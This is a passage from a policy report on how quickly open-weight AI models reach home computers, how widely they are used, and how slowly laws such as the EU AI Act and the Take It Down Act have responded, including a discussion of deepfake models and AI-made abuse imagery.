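On phones, speed matters as well as correctness. InfoQ's *Google Released Gemma 4 with a Focus on Local-First, On-Device AI Inference* (2026) lists memory requirements of 8 GB for E2B and 12 GB for E4B, which many recent phones meet. Two months after the release, pt13762104 tested the smaller model in *Taking a look at Gemma 4 E2B (QAT)* (2026). With llama.cpp on ordinary processors, it wrote 13 to 20 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read, but it took 10 to 14 seconds to process a message of about a thousand tokens before answering. pt13762104 got better results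 from LiteRT-LM, Google's own program for small devices, and called it the first viable option for phones. This is one hobbyist's judgement, but it shows that the choice of software can matter a lot even when the model and release date are the same.

Meta itself did most of the porting of Muse Glimmer. It released the model on 10 August 2026, the same day llama.cpp merged support for it. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* offers two ready-made files, one of 16.8 GB for graphics cards with 24 GB of memory and one of 19.7 GB for cards with 32 GB. In Meta's own tests on 15 benchmarks, the smaller file lost 1 percent of the full model's accuracy and the larger one lost 0.2 percent.

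The smaller file produces about 75 tokens a second on an RTX 5090, compared with a ceiling of about 107 from the speed formula. Adding a drafter, a tiny second model that predicts up to 15 tokens ahead, raises the speed to 233. The main model checks all the predictions in one pass and keeps the correct ones, so one reading of the weights can yield several tokens, which the formula doesn't account for. On a MacBook with an M4 Max chip, the drafter raised the speed much less, from 24 tokens a second to 38.

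Muse Glimmer had early faults too. The chat template in Meta's first GGUF files could give the model two conflicting instructions about how long to reason, and Meta asked people to download the files again. Meta also warns that if the model runs out of room for its reasoning, llama.cpp returns no answer and reports no error. Somebody running a benchmark would count that as a wrong answer. Scores that hobbyists publish soon after a release can therefore be too low for reasons unrelated to the model.

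The port was fast, but GPT-5 had shown similar ability a year earlier, when it scored 85 percent on GPQA-Diamond. Meta lists Muse Glimmer at 83.5 percent. Meta distilled the model from Muse Spark, its own more capable model. As with LLaMA, nearly all of the delay came before anyone had weights to convert.

### Kimi K3: a new design and a very large file

Kimi K3 was harder to port at every stage. Moonshot announced it on 16 July 2026, according to the Beijing government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). It released the weights on 27 July, along with a technical report and some of its training software, as *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reported the next day.

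The programmers of vLLM, an open-source program for running models on servers, had asked for the eleven days between the two dates for engineering work. vLLM (2026) explains that a developer usually keeps changing the model, its products and its safety work until the last minute, which leaves volunteers with a deadline that keeps changing. After the announcement, Moonshot could settle on the final version and the vLLM team could test its software with it. Selected partners tried the software before the weights were public, with approval from both Moonshot and the vLLM team.

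vLLM hopes that other developers will do the same. If they do, governments and defenders would get a short notice period before each large open-weight release, with a public end date and a hosted version to test in the meantime. Eleven days is long enough to run an evaluation, though hardly long enough to act on a bad result.

Much of the preparation concerned the fixed-size running summaries that most of Kimi K3's layers use to save memory. When two requests begin with the same long text, a server can normally reuse its work on the shared part, up to almost any token, but with running summaries it can resume only from a point where it saved a copy. The copies are large, so existing software saved them thousands of tokens apart, and a server could end up reusing no work between two nearly identical requests. The vLLM and Moonshot teams changed the core of the program so that a server could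 save and find copies at much shorter intervals.

llama.cpp had no official support for the new design when the weights came out. A volunteer, GrEarl, in *Kimi K3 GGUF*, made a port by following a draft of the code that another programmer had proposed. GrEarl's first upload, of about a terabyte, could not load at all. Among other faults, hundreds of the labels for blocks of weights were longer than llama.cpp's limit of 64 characters, the first file lacked the vocabulary, and the parts of the model that process images had got mixed in with the text model.

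GrEarl rebuilt all 94 files on 28 July, the day after Moonshot published the weights. A later pass to improve the rounding took 38.5 minutes on rented graphics cards and cost less than $8, so computing power was not the obstacle. But GrEarl did not own a machine large enough to run the result, so other people had to test it.

One of them ran it the same day on a rented Amazon server with eight B200 accelerators. The model loaded in under two minutes and wrote about 17.5 tokens a second. It answered factual questions sensibly and could call outside tools. But the port crashed on machines without a graphics card, and the chat interface could return an empty reply without an extra patch. Nobody had measured how much quality the model had lost. In *Kimi K3 GGUF*, another volunteer, qtum, ran two other versions on a server with eight H100 accelerators and 2 TB of ordinary memory.

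Official support seems to have come some weeks later. Daily News' *llama.cpp Release b10853 Adds Recurrent-State Rollback Support for Kimi-K3* describes an addition to existing Kimi K3 support. Based on how quickly llama.cpp's build numbers rose between April and August, b10853 dates from around mid-September. For people who rely on official versions of home software, the delay was therefore probably between a few days and seven weeks.

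Ports of similar size also differ widely in quality. The smallest version in Unsloth's guide to Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is 594 GB and needs 610 GB of memory, about as much as twenty RTX 5090s have together. Its top choice for the next token is the same as the original model's 79 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for an 861 GB version. Unsloth also measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. The original scored 1.46, Unsloth's smallest version 2.58, and a rival's slightly larger version 54.56. Unsloth was comparing its own product with a competitor's, but a difference that large means the rival's version was close to useless, although it would count as a port in any list of dates.

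Unsloth suggests running the 594 GB version at home on an NVIDIA DGX Station, or on a Mac Studio linked to a second machine with 128 GB of memory. Both are expensive. Daily News' *Running the 2.8T Kimi-k3 Model Locally via llama.cpp* reports second-hand that one enthusiast got 0.23 tokens a second from a workstation with 512 GB of memory and two professional graphics cards. At that speed, an answer of a thousand tokens would take about 72 minutes.

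The date of a first port can therefore be a poor guide to when a particular person can use a model. Commey treats the time between the publication of the weights and effective use as a separate quantity, which can differ between attackers and defenders, but the main version of Commey's model sets it to zero. Zero is about right for gpt-oss-20b on a good laptop, but far too low for Kimi K3 if the defender is a volunteer who maintains software at home.

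## How widely downloadable models are used

A working port lets anyone with a suitable machine run a model, but it doesn't show how many people do. Nobody has to report using a private copy, so researchers count what leaves a public trace, such as downloads or traffic through hosting services. These counts differ even on which models are most popular.

### Downloads and derivatives

The broadest count is in *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face and found 2.04 billion downloads from November 2023 to March 2026. Qwen models accounted for 46 percent of these and Llama models for 23 percent. About three-quarters of downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which take up 5 GB or less at four bits per weight.

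Lambert and Brand also counted derivatives, which are models made by training a published model further. Uploaders usually name the parent model in a tag, so the count shows which models people build on.

| Family | Downloads | How fast it grew |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 942 million by March 2026 | from 1 to 69 percent of new derivatives between January 2024 and February 2026; passed Llama in total downloads in September 2025 |
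| Llama | 476 million by March 2026 | 44 percent of new derivatives in August 2024, four months after Llama 3 |
| DeepSeek | 128 million by January 2026 | nearly half of all downloads of models above 250 billion parameters, 15 months after V3 |
| gpt-oss | 79 million by March 2026 | 4 percent of all downloads within eight months of release |
| Gemma | 54 million by May 2026 for two Gemma 3 models alone | about 10 percent of new derivatives by its second year |

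Qwen took about two years to go from almost nothing to its present lead. The French company Mistral rose much faster, reaching 57 percent of new derivatives in December 2023, about three months after releasing its first model. By February 2026, all European developers together had 4 percent.

### Why downloads mislead

Hugging Face counts a download whenever a program requests a model's files, so the number of downloads can differ widely from the number of people using a model. Many software teams run automatic tests each time they change their code, and each test may download the model again. A team whose tests downloaded a model a hundred times a day would add 36,500 downloads a year even if nobody used the model, while a hospital that downloaded it once and served it to 5,000 staff would add only one.

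Repeated downloads raise the counts of small models more than those of large ones. Lambert and Brand note that a 1.5-billion-parameter model routinely gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as a 400-billion-parameter one, partly because it is easier to use in automatic tests. This adds a good deal to Qwen's total. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all the models from six other developers, including OpenAI, Mistral and NVIDIA.

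The same counts miss many home users, who often download GGUF copies that volunteers upload under their own names. Lambert and Brand leave these copies out of their derivative figures. For one family of small models, *Darwin Family* (2026) lists about 33,000 downloads of the official files and about 63,600 of other people's copies, mostly in GGUF format. Copies probably make up a smaller share of downloads for a family like Qwen, because companies automatically download its official files.

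Lambert and Brand acknowledge most of these faults but maintain that downloads correlate strongly with every other measure of use. Llama is a large exception in their own data. It gained about 150 million downloads between September 2025 and March 2026, although by August 2025 it had dropped out of the ten most used open models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of hosted models.

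Scientific papers offer a partial check, because researchers normally state which models they used. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million papers for model names and trained a classifier to separate papers that used a model from those that only mentioned one. This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026. Among the 2026 papers that relied on a single model family, 44 percent used an open-weight one. Qwen was the most used of these, followed by Llama, DeepSeek, Gemma and gpt-oss, which broadly matches the order by downloads.

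But science is not typical of other work, and the growth is uneven even within science. Dunivin found that researchers at Chinese institutions had 2.23 times the odds of choosing an open-weight model, after adjusting for date and field. Readers can also rarely tell from a paper whether the model ran on a desktop or a university cluster.

### Hosted traffic

Hosting services can measure actual use because every request passes through their systems. On OpenRouter, open-weight models handled 31 percent of tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 78 percent in the week of 23 November 2026 (OpenRouter, *State of AI, 2026*, 2026). Vercel, which runs a similar service for web developers, reported 56 percent for August 2026 (Kitson, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, 2026).

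Large companies use open models less. The software company Databricks publishes an index based on more than 10,000 organisations (Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise*, 2026). Blake's *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (2026) reports that the open-weight share rose from 7.3 percent in July to 30.9 percent in November, counting only models that Databricks hosts itself. A September survey of about 400 American decision-makers for the investment firm Menlo Ventures led to an estimate of 19 percent, up from 11 percent a year earlier (Menlo Ventures' *2026*, 2026).

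The differences mostly reflect who the customers are. Developers go to OpenRouter to compare models and switch between them, which makes them more likely to pick a cheap one. A bank that buys directly from Anthropic doesn't appear in OpenRouter's data.

Measuring use by tokens also gives a few heavy users great weight. In November, software agents sent 79 percent of OpenRouter's tokens but made 21 percent of the requests, because an agent sends its instructions and earlier work back to the model at every step. The average agent request in October carried 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for the average human request. A rise in the open-weight share of tokens can therefore come from fairly few companies moving their agents to a cheaper model.

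### Where the money goes

The evidence from spending looks quite different. In an earlier Menlo Ventures report, Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) estimated that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together had 88 percent of the American enterprise market for models accessed through an application programming interface (API). They call this a share of "usage", but explain in a footnote that it approximates dollars spent. To estimate it, they asked 495 decision-makers which models handled their workloads, weighted the answers by company size, and compared the results with published finances.

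By September 2026 the three companies' combined share had risen to 95 percent, even as open models gained ground in tokens. Price accounts for the apparent conflict. 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, an article on the Menlo Ventures survey, gives average prices of $0.13 per million tokens for open models and $0.70 for closed ones. If open models handle 19 percent of tokens at those prices, their share of spending is:

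(19 × 0.13) ÷ (19 × 0.13 + 81 × 0.70) ≈ 4 percent

The 88 percent share that Menlo Ventures reports is good evidence that closed models earn most of the money, but weaker evidence about how much work they do. The 2025 estimate of total spending also left out fees to companies that rent out computing for running models, and many firms use open weights this way. Menlo Ventures invests in both Anthropic and OpenRouter.

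Surveys of individual developers give even higher figures. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), 79 percent of developers said they used open models, 71 percent used closed ones, and half used both. These figures count a developer who tried Qwen once the same as one who runs a business on it. Open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. The most common complaint was the cost of infrastructure, cited by 27 percent of respondents, while 17 percent said the models weren't good enough. Mozilla promotes open AI, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate these difficulties.

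### Home servers visible from the internet

The security researchers SentinelLABS and the internet-mapping company Censys scanned the internet for computers running Ollama, a free program for using models at home. Their scan is the closest thing to a census of local use. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but an owner can open it to the internet by changing one setting. Anyone can then find it and often use it without a password.

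SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports that the scan found 175,108 such servers in 130 countries over 293 days. China had just over 30 percent of them, according to The Hacker News (2026). More than a third of all the servers appeared only once, while about 23,000 appeared more than a hundred times and accounted for three-quarters of all observations.

It is hard to tell how many of these servers were in homes. When SentinelLABS sorted them by type of network, 56 percent were on fixed telecom connections, a category that includes home internet providers. In a broader grouping, 32 percent were on telecom or residential networks and another 32 percent were with the largest cloud companies. The telecom shares correspond to between 56,000 and 98,000 servers on the kind of connections homes and small offices use. These servers stored more models on average than the others but were less often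 running one.

Most Ollama users never change the setting, so the scan misses them, and nobody knows how many such users there are. The scan may also count some machines twice, because home internet addresses change.

Judging by the models on them, these servers seem to run on fairly ordinary hardware. The most common model size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, found on 26 percent of servers, and 72 percent of the compression formats used four bits per parameter. A 14-billion-parameter model takes up 7 GB at that precision, which fits on a mid-range gaming card. None of these sources counts how many home machines have enough memory for a given model. Such a count would give only an upper limit on home use, since people buy gaming cards mainly to play games.

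### How much use is on commodity hardware

The different measures rank the model families in ways that help to separate home use from hosted use.

| Measure | Leading open-weight families |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face downloads to March 2026 | Qwen 46%, Llama 23% |
| Scientific papers using one family, first half of 2026 | Qwen 22%, Llama 8.6%, DeepSeek 3.0%, Gemma 1.9%, gpt-oss 0.7% |
| Ollama servers visible from the internet | Llama first, Qwen second, Gemma third |
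| American companies' spending on open models, September 2026 | Kimi 61%, DeepSeek 15%, GLM 11%, Llama 7%, Qwen 3% |

Llama, Qwen and Gemma, which all come in small sizes, are the most common models on home and small-office servers. Companies spend 87 percent of their open-model budget on Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM, whose current models need a server or at least an expensive workstation. The open models that compete with frontier models therefore run mostly in data centres, even though anyone may download them.

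A rough calculation suggests that home use accounts for a small share of open-model tokens. 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026) reports a Menlo Ventures estimate that open-model use is about 2,900 trillion tokens a month. One percent of that is nearly a trillion tokens a day. A person who sent a home model fifty requests a day, each the size of a typical human request on OpenRouter, would use 175,000 tokens a day, so about 5.5 million such people would be needed to reach 1 percent. If home users ran agents, fewer would be needed, but still hundreds of thousands.

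Judging by the size of the hosted market, home machines probably handle at most a few percent of open-weight tokens, though nobody has measured this directly. The share of people who use open-weight models at home could be much larger, because agents account for most tokens and someone who asks a laptop model three questions a day uses very few.

Privacy and freedom from monitoring are better reasons to run a model at home than saving money. The electricity for a million tokens of output on an RTX 5090 costs about 17 cents, more than the average hosted price of 13 cents for open models. This comparison slightly favors hosting, because most hosted tokens are input, which is cheaper to process. But the hosted price also covers the hardware, and the hosted model is usually far more capable.

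### Downloadable deepfake models

The lack of monitoring matters most for uses that a hosting company would block. Image generators are the best-documented example, because they need less memory than strong language models and people have run them at home since 2022.

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, studied models for making deepfakes, realistic synthetic images of identifiable people. They found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, with a combined 14.9 million downloads since November 2022. Four-fifths were LoRAs, small files that adjust an existing model without changing its original weights. Anyone who has the base model can add a LoRA and produce any number of pictures of its subject.

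They also labelled 15,349 variants of two image generators, Stable Diffusion and Flux, by hand. Of the roughly 2,000 that depicted real people, 96 percent depicted women. Some of the people depicted on Civitai were hardly public figures, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. People who wanted to make deepfakes took up Flux, the better model, almost as soon as it came out in August 2024. The number of new celebrity models jumped that month, and by December 44 percent of new Flux LoRAs on Civitai depicted real people.

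According to online tutorials, people can train a LoRA in as little as 15 minutes with 20 photographs and a graphics card that has 24 GB of memory. Hawkins and colleagues did not test this claim, and for ethical reasons they generated no images. Their figures therefore show supply and demand but not how many pictures people made or how many were sexual. Only 14.5 percent of the celebrity models had the tag "sexy" and far fewer had "nude", but Civitai forbade sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to avoid such tags. A second study, *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, examined more than 40 million images and 230,000 models from the same site and also found many models of real people, as well as a disproportionate rise in sexual and other explicit content.

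In late May 2025, within three weeks of the Oxford study's release, Civitai promised to remove every model of a real person, including all those in the study (Oxford Internet Institute (2025)). The decision did not affect copies that people had already downloaded.

### Slow organisations and small groups

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that the pace of AI's effects depends more on how people and organisations change than on what models can do. They call AI transformative and expect rapid progress to continue, but they see a widening gap between tasks whose results a computer can check and open-ended work, where models do less well.

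*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, gives the example of factory electrification. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they had rearranged their buildings, machines and jobs around electricity. On this view, a hospital that downloads a strong model has taken the easy step, but still has to connect the model to its records, decide who is responsible for mistakes and retrain its staff.

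Much of the usage data fits the argument that change is slow. Developers try open models far more often than they put them into production. Only 10 percent of AI developers in the Menlo Ventures survey trained models further for their own purposes, and 91 percent of those relied on outside partners. Few organisations, then, use the main freedom that open weights give them, which is to modify the model. The fourfold rise in Databricks' figures over four months is only weak evidence against slow change, because a company that already sends its work through a gateway can replace one model with another by changing a setting, without reorganising anything.

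The argument concerns typical organisations, but some harms need only a few capable users. Only 2,804 people had uploaded all the celebrity models on Civitai, and one of them had uploaded 975. Once they had done the skilled work, other people could use the models with little effort or knowledge. Software exploits spread in a similar way. The harm to victims of an attack like the ones on Firefox does not depend on how many groups could have carried it out.

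A small group doesn't have to retrain staff or satisfy a compliance department, but it faces other obstacles. Fraudsters still have to move the money, and the deepfake makers depended on a website that eventually removed their work. Such obstacles can slow a harm even after nobody can control the model. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan consider society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. A bank that checks unusual payments by telephone, for example, is harder to defraud whether one criminal has a good model or everyone does.

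## How long laws and rules have taken

Legislatures and regulators date their documents, so how long a law takes is much easier to measure than how many people run a model at home. The European Union's AI Act has the longest record, and it deals directly with models that anyone can download.

### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission, which drafts and enforces EU law, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The European Parliament and the national governments agreed on it in December 2023, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enters into force* (2024). Nearly all of its duties had later starting dates, and lawmakers have since moved some of those dates. The current dates are in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* and the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

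| Date | What happened or will happen |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | the Commission proposed the Act |
| December 2023 | Parliament and governments agreed on the text |
| 1 August 2024 | the Act entered into force |
| 2 February 2025 | the first bans applied |
| 2 August 2025 | duties began for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | the Commission gained power to enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2026 | a ban on systems that make intimate images without consent applied |
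| 2 August 2027 | duties begin for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | rules begin for stand-alone high-risk systems, originally due in August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | rules begin for high-risk systems built into products, originally due in August 2027 |

A general-purpose model is one that can do a wide range of tasks. As a rule of thumb, the Commission includes any model that generates language, images or video and took more than 10²³ operations to train. By the usual formula for training operations (6 × parameters × tokens), a 32-billion-parameter model passes this threshold after training on about half a trillion tokens, so nearly every language model that people run on a gaming card counts as general-purpose.

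The provider of such a model must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties and don't need a representative, as long as the licence allows free use and modification without charge and the weights and design are public. They must still follow a copyright policy and publish the summary.

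The exemption ends if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider then has to test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, whether or not it publishes the weights.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself, order changes and impose fines. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

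### American rules made and withdrawn

American governments acted faster, but most of their measures did not last. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also gave the Commerce Department 270 days to study open weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published that study at the end of July 2024. NTIA found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended that the government keep collecting evidence so it could act if the risks grew.

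On 15 January 2025 the Commerce Department published the first American export rule for model weights. It required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but exempted all published weights because officials judged that their benefits currently outweighed their risks. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one. If open-weight models lag closed ones by about six months, a closed model would have become exempt about six months after its release.

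President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek published R1. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the export rule and told officials not to enforce it, two days before companies had to start complying. The order had lasted less than 15 months and the rule four. Neither had restricted anyone's freedom to publish weights. (The federal government returned to the subject in 2026 with a directive in June and a voluntary accord with AI companies in September.)

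California needed two attempts to enact a law on frontier AI. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have made developers of the most expensive models write safety plans and keep the ability to shut down a model, though only the copies they controlled. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, partly because it covered only large models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. Exactly a year later he signed Wiener's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It still covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so Newsom's objection about small models applies to it too.

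### From Stable Diffusion to the Take It Down Act

All these rules deal with possible future harms. The history of image generators shows how long a remedy took when people were already being harmed.

Stability AI published the weights of its image generator Stable Diffusion on 22 August 2022. Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, compared it to OpenAI's DALL-E, with the crucial difference that Stability AI had "released the whole thing". OpenAI had announced DALL-E 2, a closed model, that April. If the two models count as comparable, it took under five months for such a model to reach home computers, since Stable Diffusion ran on them from the start. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* gave its memory use as 6.9 GB, which many gaming graphics cards had.

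The release included a filter for unwanted images, but Stability AI noted that users could easily adjust its settings. The licence made users responsible for legal and ethical use.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, began monitoring AI-made images in early 2023. It gave its first warning in June, when it had found seven web addresses with such material. In September the IWF examined 11,108 AI images shared on a single dark-web forum. According to its report *‘Worst nightmares’ come true* (2023), 2,978 of them broke British law, and 2,562 of those looked realistic enough for the law to treat them like photographs. Some showed real children who had been abused in the past, because offenders had trained models on the old pictures of them.

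It is hard to prove which model made a given image, but the Associated Press' *AI-generated child sexual abuse images could flood the internet* (2023) named Stable Diffusion as an example of the tools involved. Dan Sexton, the IWF's chief technology officer, believed that offenders had downloaded open-source software, run it on their own computers and modified it. He called this "a much harder problem to fix", as quoted in CARE's *Open source AI is being used by paedophiles* (2023).

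Sexual deepfakes of adults spread over the same period. Hawkins and colleagues cite a count of sexually explicit deepfakes that rose 87 percent between 2022 and 2023. Several US states had passed laws on such images by early 2025, but no federal law banned making them. The federal government responded with the Take It Down Act, which deals with sharing them.

| Step | Date | Months since Stable Diffusion's release |
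|---|---|---|
| Stability AI publishes the weights | 22 August 2022 | 0 |
| IWF gives its first warning | June 2023 | about 10 |
| Senator Ted Cruz presents the bill | 18 June 2024 | 22 |
| President Trump signs it | 19 May 2025 | 33 |
| Platforms have to remove images on request | 19 May 2026 | 45 |

The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people, real or synthetic, without their consent (Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). Platforms had another year to prepare for their duty to remove an image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, began enforcing this duty the day it took effect. It had already written to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, to remind them of the deadline. Neither Hugging Face nor Civitai was among them (FTC, 2026).

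The agency also warned 12 websites that offered to "nudify" photographs that they could face penalties of up to $53,088 per offence, according to ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act*. The agency can write to the operators of such websites, but someone who runs Stable Diffusion at home does not need a website to make these pictures. That person breaks the Act by publishing a picture, not by making it, and can alter the picture slightly so that it is no longer an identical copy.

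The 45 months are only a rough measure of how long Congress took to respond. People had made fake nude pictures with Photoshop long before 2022, and the Act also covers real photographs, so it was not simply a response to Stable Diffusion. One could reasonably start the count years earlier.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) points out that in Britain, AI-made sexual abuse images of children are criminal under the same laws as other child abuse images. Those laws date from 1978 and 2009, so police could act from the day Stable Diffusion came out. The laws did not prevent the harm, though. In 2025 the IWF assessed 8,029 AI-made images and videos as showing realistic child sexual abuse, according to its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026).

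### Five consumer lags or ten

The AI Act took about 63 months to go from the European Commission's proposal to the point where the Commission could fine the makers of general-purpose models. That is about ten times as long as frontier AI takes to reach ordinary computers if the lag is 6 months, or about five times as long if it is 12 months. The model scores from 2026 fit the 12-month lag better.

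GPT-3 was the best-known large language model when the Commission made its proposal. Meta announced LLaMA 22 months later. By the time the Commission could fine anybody, people had been able to run a model as capable as GPT-3 on a laptop for more than three years.

A 12-month lag also means that home machines in August 2026 could do roughly what frontier models could do in August 2025. Muse Glimmer fits this well. Meta released the home-sized model eight days after the Commission's powers began, and it nearly matched GPT-5's science score from a year earlier.

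### Whether the comparison is fair

The ratio of five or ten makes the law look slower than it is. It compares the time to pass one law with the time each new ability takes to spread, but most of the 63 months will not recur with each new model. The Commission already has its powers, and the Act covers a model released today without another vote.

The starting date is also debatable. The 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models, and lawmakers added them during the negotiations. The wait was 44 months if counted from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when the public first took much notice of such models.

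A better test is how quickly authorities can use or adjust the powers they already have. In January 2026, sexual images of real people made with Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, caused a scandal. That same month, the European Commission opened a formal investigation of X under the Digital Services Act (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The Act is an older law on online platforms, so the Commission did not need a new AI law to start.

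Starting a case is much quicker than finishing one. The Commission had opened an earlier case against X under the same Act in December 2023, over matters such as misleading verification badges, and did not impose its first fine until December 2025. The consumer lag could have passed at least twice in those two years.

Lawmakers can also amend a law faster than they can write one. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* proposed changes to the AI Act in November 2025. Negotiators agreed on them on 7 May 2026, Parliament approved them by 423 votes to 57 on 16 June, and they entered into force on 27 July, a little over eight months after the proposal. One of the changes bans systems that make intimate images without consent. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* links this ban to the Grok scandal, which happened less than a year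 before the ban took effect.

| Wait | Months | In lags of 12 months | In lags of 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: proposal to enforcement powers | 63 | 5.3 | 10.5 |
| ChatGPT's release to the same powers | 44 | 3.7 | 7.3 |
| Stable Diffusion's release to American platform duties | 45 | 3.8 | 7.5 |
| California: SB 1047's introduction to SB 53 taking effect | 23 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| First Digital Services Act case against X: opening to fine | 24 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
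| Grok investigation to the EU ban | 10 to 11 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| AI Act amendment: proposal to entry into force | 8 | 0.7 | 1.3 |

By this fairer measure, a government that already has a law in place can respond in about the time an ability takes to reach home computers. But the evidence is thin, and the fast cases were unusually easy. Hardly anyone defends nudification apps, and much of the same amendment consisted of delays that many companies wanted. A quick change that imposed heavy costs on a large industry would be better evidence.

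Comparing only the number of months also leaves out what the authority can do once it acts. The Commission can order X to change Grok because X operates it. If the images had come from a model running on thousands of home computers, an investigation opened on the same day would have achieved much less.

### Legislating, standards, staff and enforcement

Negotiating and formally adopting the AI Act took a little over 39 of the 63 months. Lawmakers deliberately added the other 24 by giving companies a year to prepare for their duties on general-purpose models, then making the Commission wait another year before it could enforce them. A faster parliament would have shortened only the negotiation and adoption.

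Technical standards caused a different delay. The Act states in general terms what a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must achieve, and relies on standards bodies to turn this into procedures a company can follow. The standards were late, and so were many of the national authorities meant to supervise the systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives both as reasons for postponing the high-risk rules by 16 months for stand-alone systems and 12 months for those inside products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* notes that work on the standards continues in the meantime.

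The postponement did not change the dates for the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which include frontier models. Providers of these models can follow a code of practice instead of waiting for standards.

Staffing is harder to measure in months. The amending regulation calls on the Commission to give its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, enough permanent staff with technical expertise. If a national authority asks the office to act against an AI system that only the office supervises, the regulation gives the office up to four months to say whether it will, and in that time an open-weight model can nearly catch up with a closed one.

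Enforcement began gently. The European Commission says its preferred first tool is "technical compliance dialogues" with providers, and writes that "in one important way, nothing changes in August". It reserves its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. This may well get results sooner than a fine that a company contests in court for years, but it gives outsiders few dates by which to judge the approach. It also works best with companies that want to stay on good terms with the Commission.

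Because older models get extra time, similar models can have different deadlines. LG's EXAONE 4.0 and OpenAI's gpt-oss are of similar ability, and people can run both at home. LG published EXAONE 4.0 in July 2025, so if it is on the EU market, LG has until August 2027 to comply. OpenAI published gpt-oss on 5 August 2025, three days after the cut-off, and had duties immediately.

### What compute thresholds catch

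The EU and California both apply their strictest rules to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, called a compute threshold. The usual formula for estimating training computation shows which models are above or below it. For mixture-of-experts models, the formula counts only the active parameters.

| Training run | Active parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Over 10²⁵ (EU) | Over 10²⁶ (California) |
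|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | yes | no |
| DeepSeek V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | no | no |
| A typical dense model for a gaming card | 32 billion | 30 trillion | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | no | no |
| Distilling a stronger model into it | 32 billion | 10 billion | 1.9 × 10²¹ | no | no |

Training DeepSeek V3 took about a third of the computation set as the EU's threshold. DeepSeek built R1 on top of V3, and R1 would have crossed the threshold only if the extra training had taken about twice as much computation as V3 did. R1, one of the most important open-weight releases so far, was therefore probably below the threshold.

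Home-sized models are further from the limit than they may seem. A dense 32-billion-parameter model would need 52 trillion tokens of training to reach 10²⁵ operations and 520 trillion to reach 10²⁶. Distillation adds almost nothing to the total. In the last row of the table, the student's extra training takes about a five-thousandth of the EU limit, even though the teacher may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

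Better training methods also bring more abilities under a fixed computation limit over time. If, as Ho and colleagues estimate, the computation needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, an ability that first took 10²⁶ operations takes 10²⁵ after about 15 months. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites a slower projection, in which training costs fall a thousandfold in five years, or about fourfold a year. At that rate, the same drop would take about 20 months.

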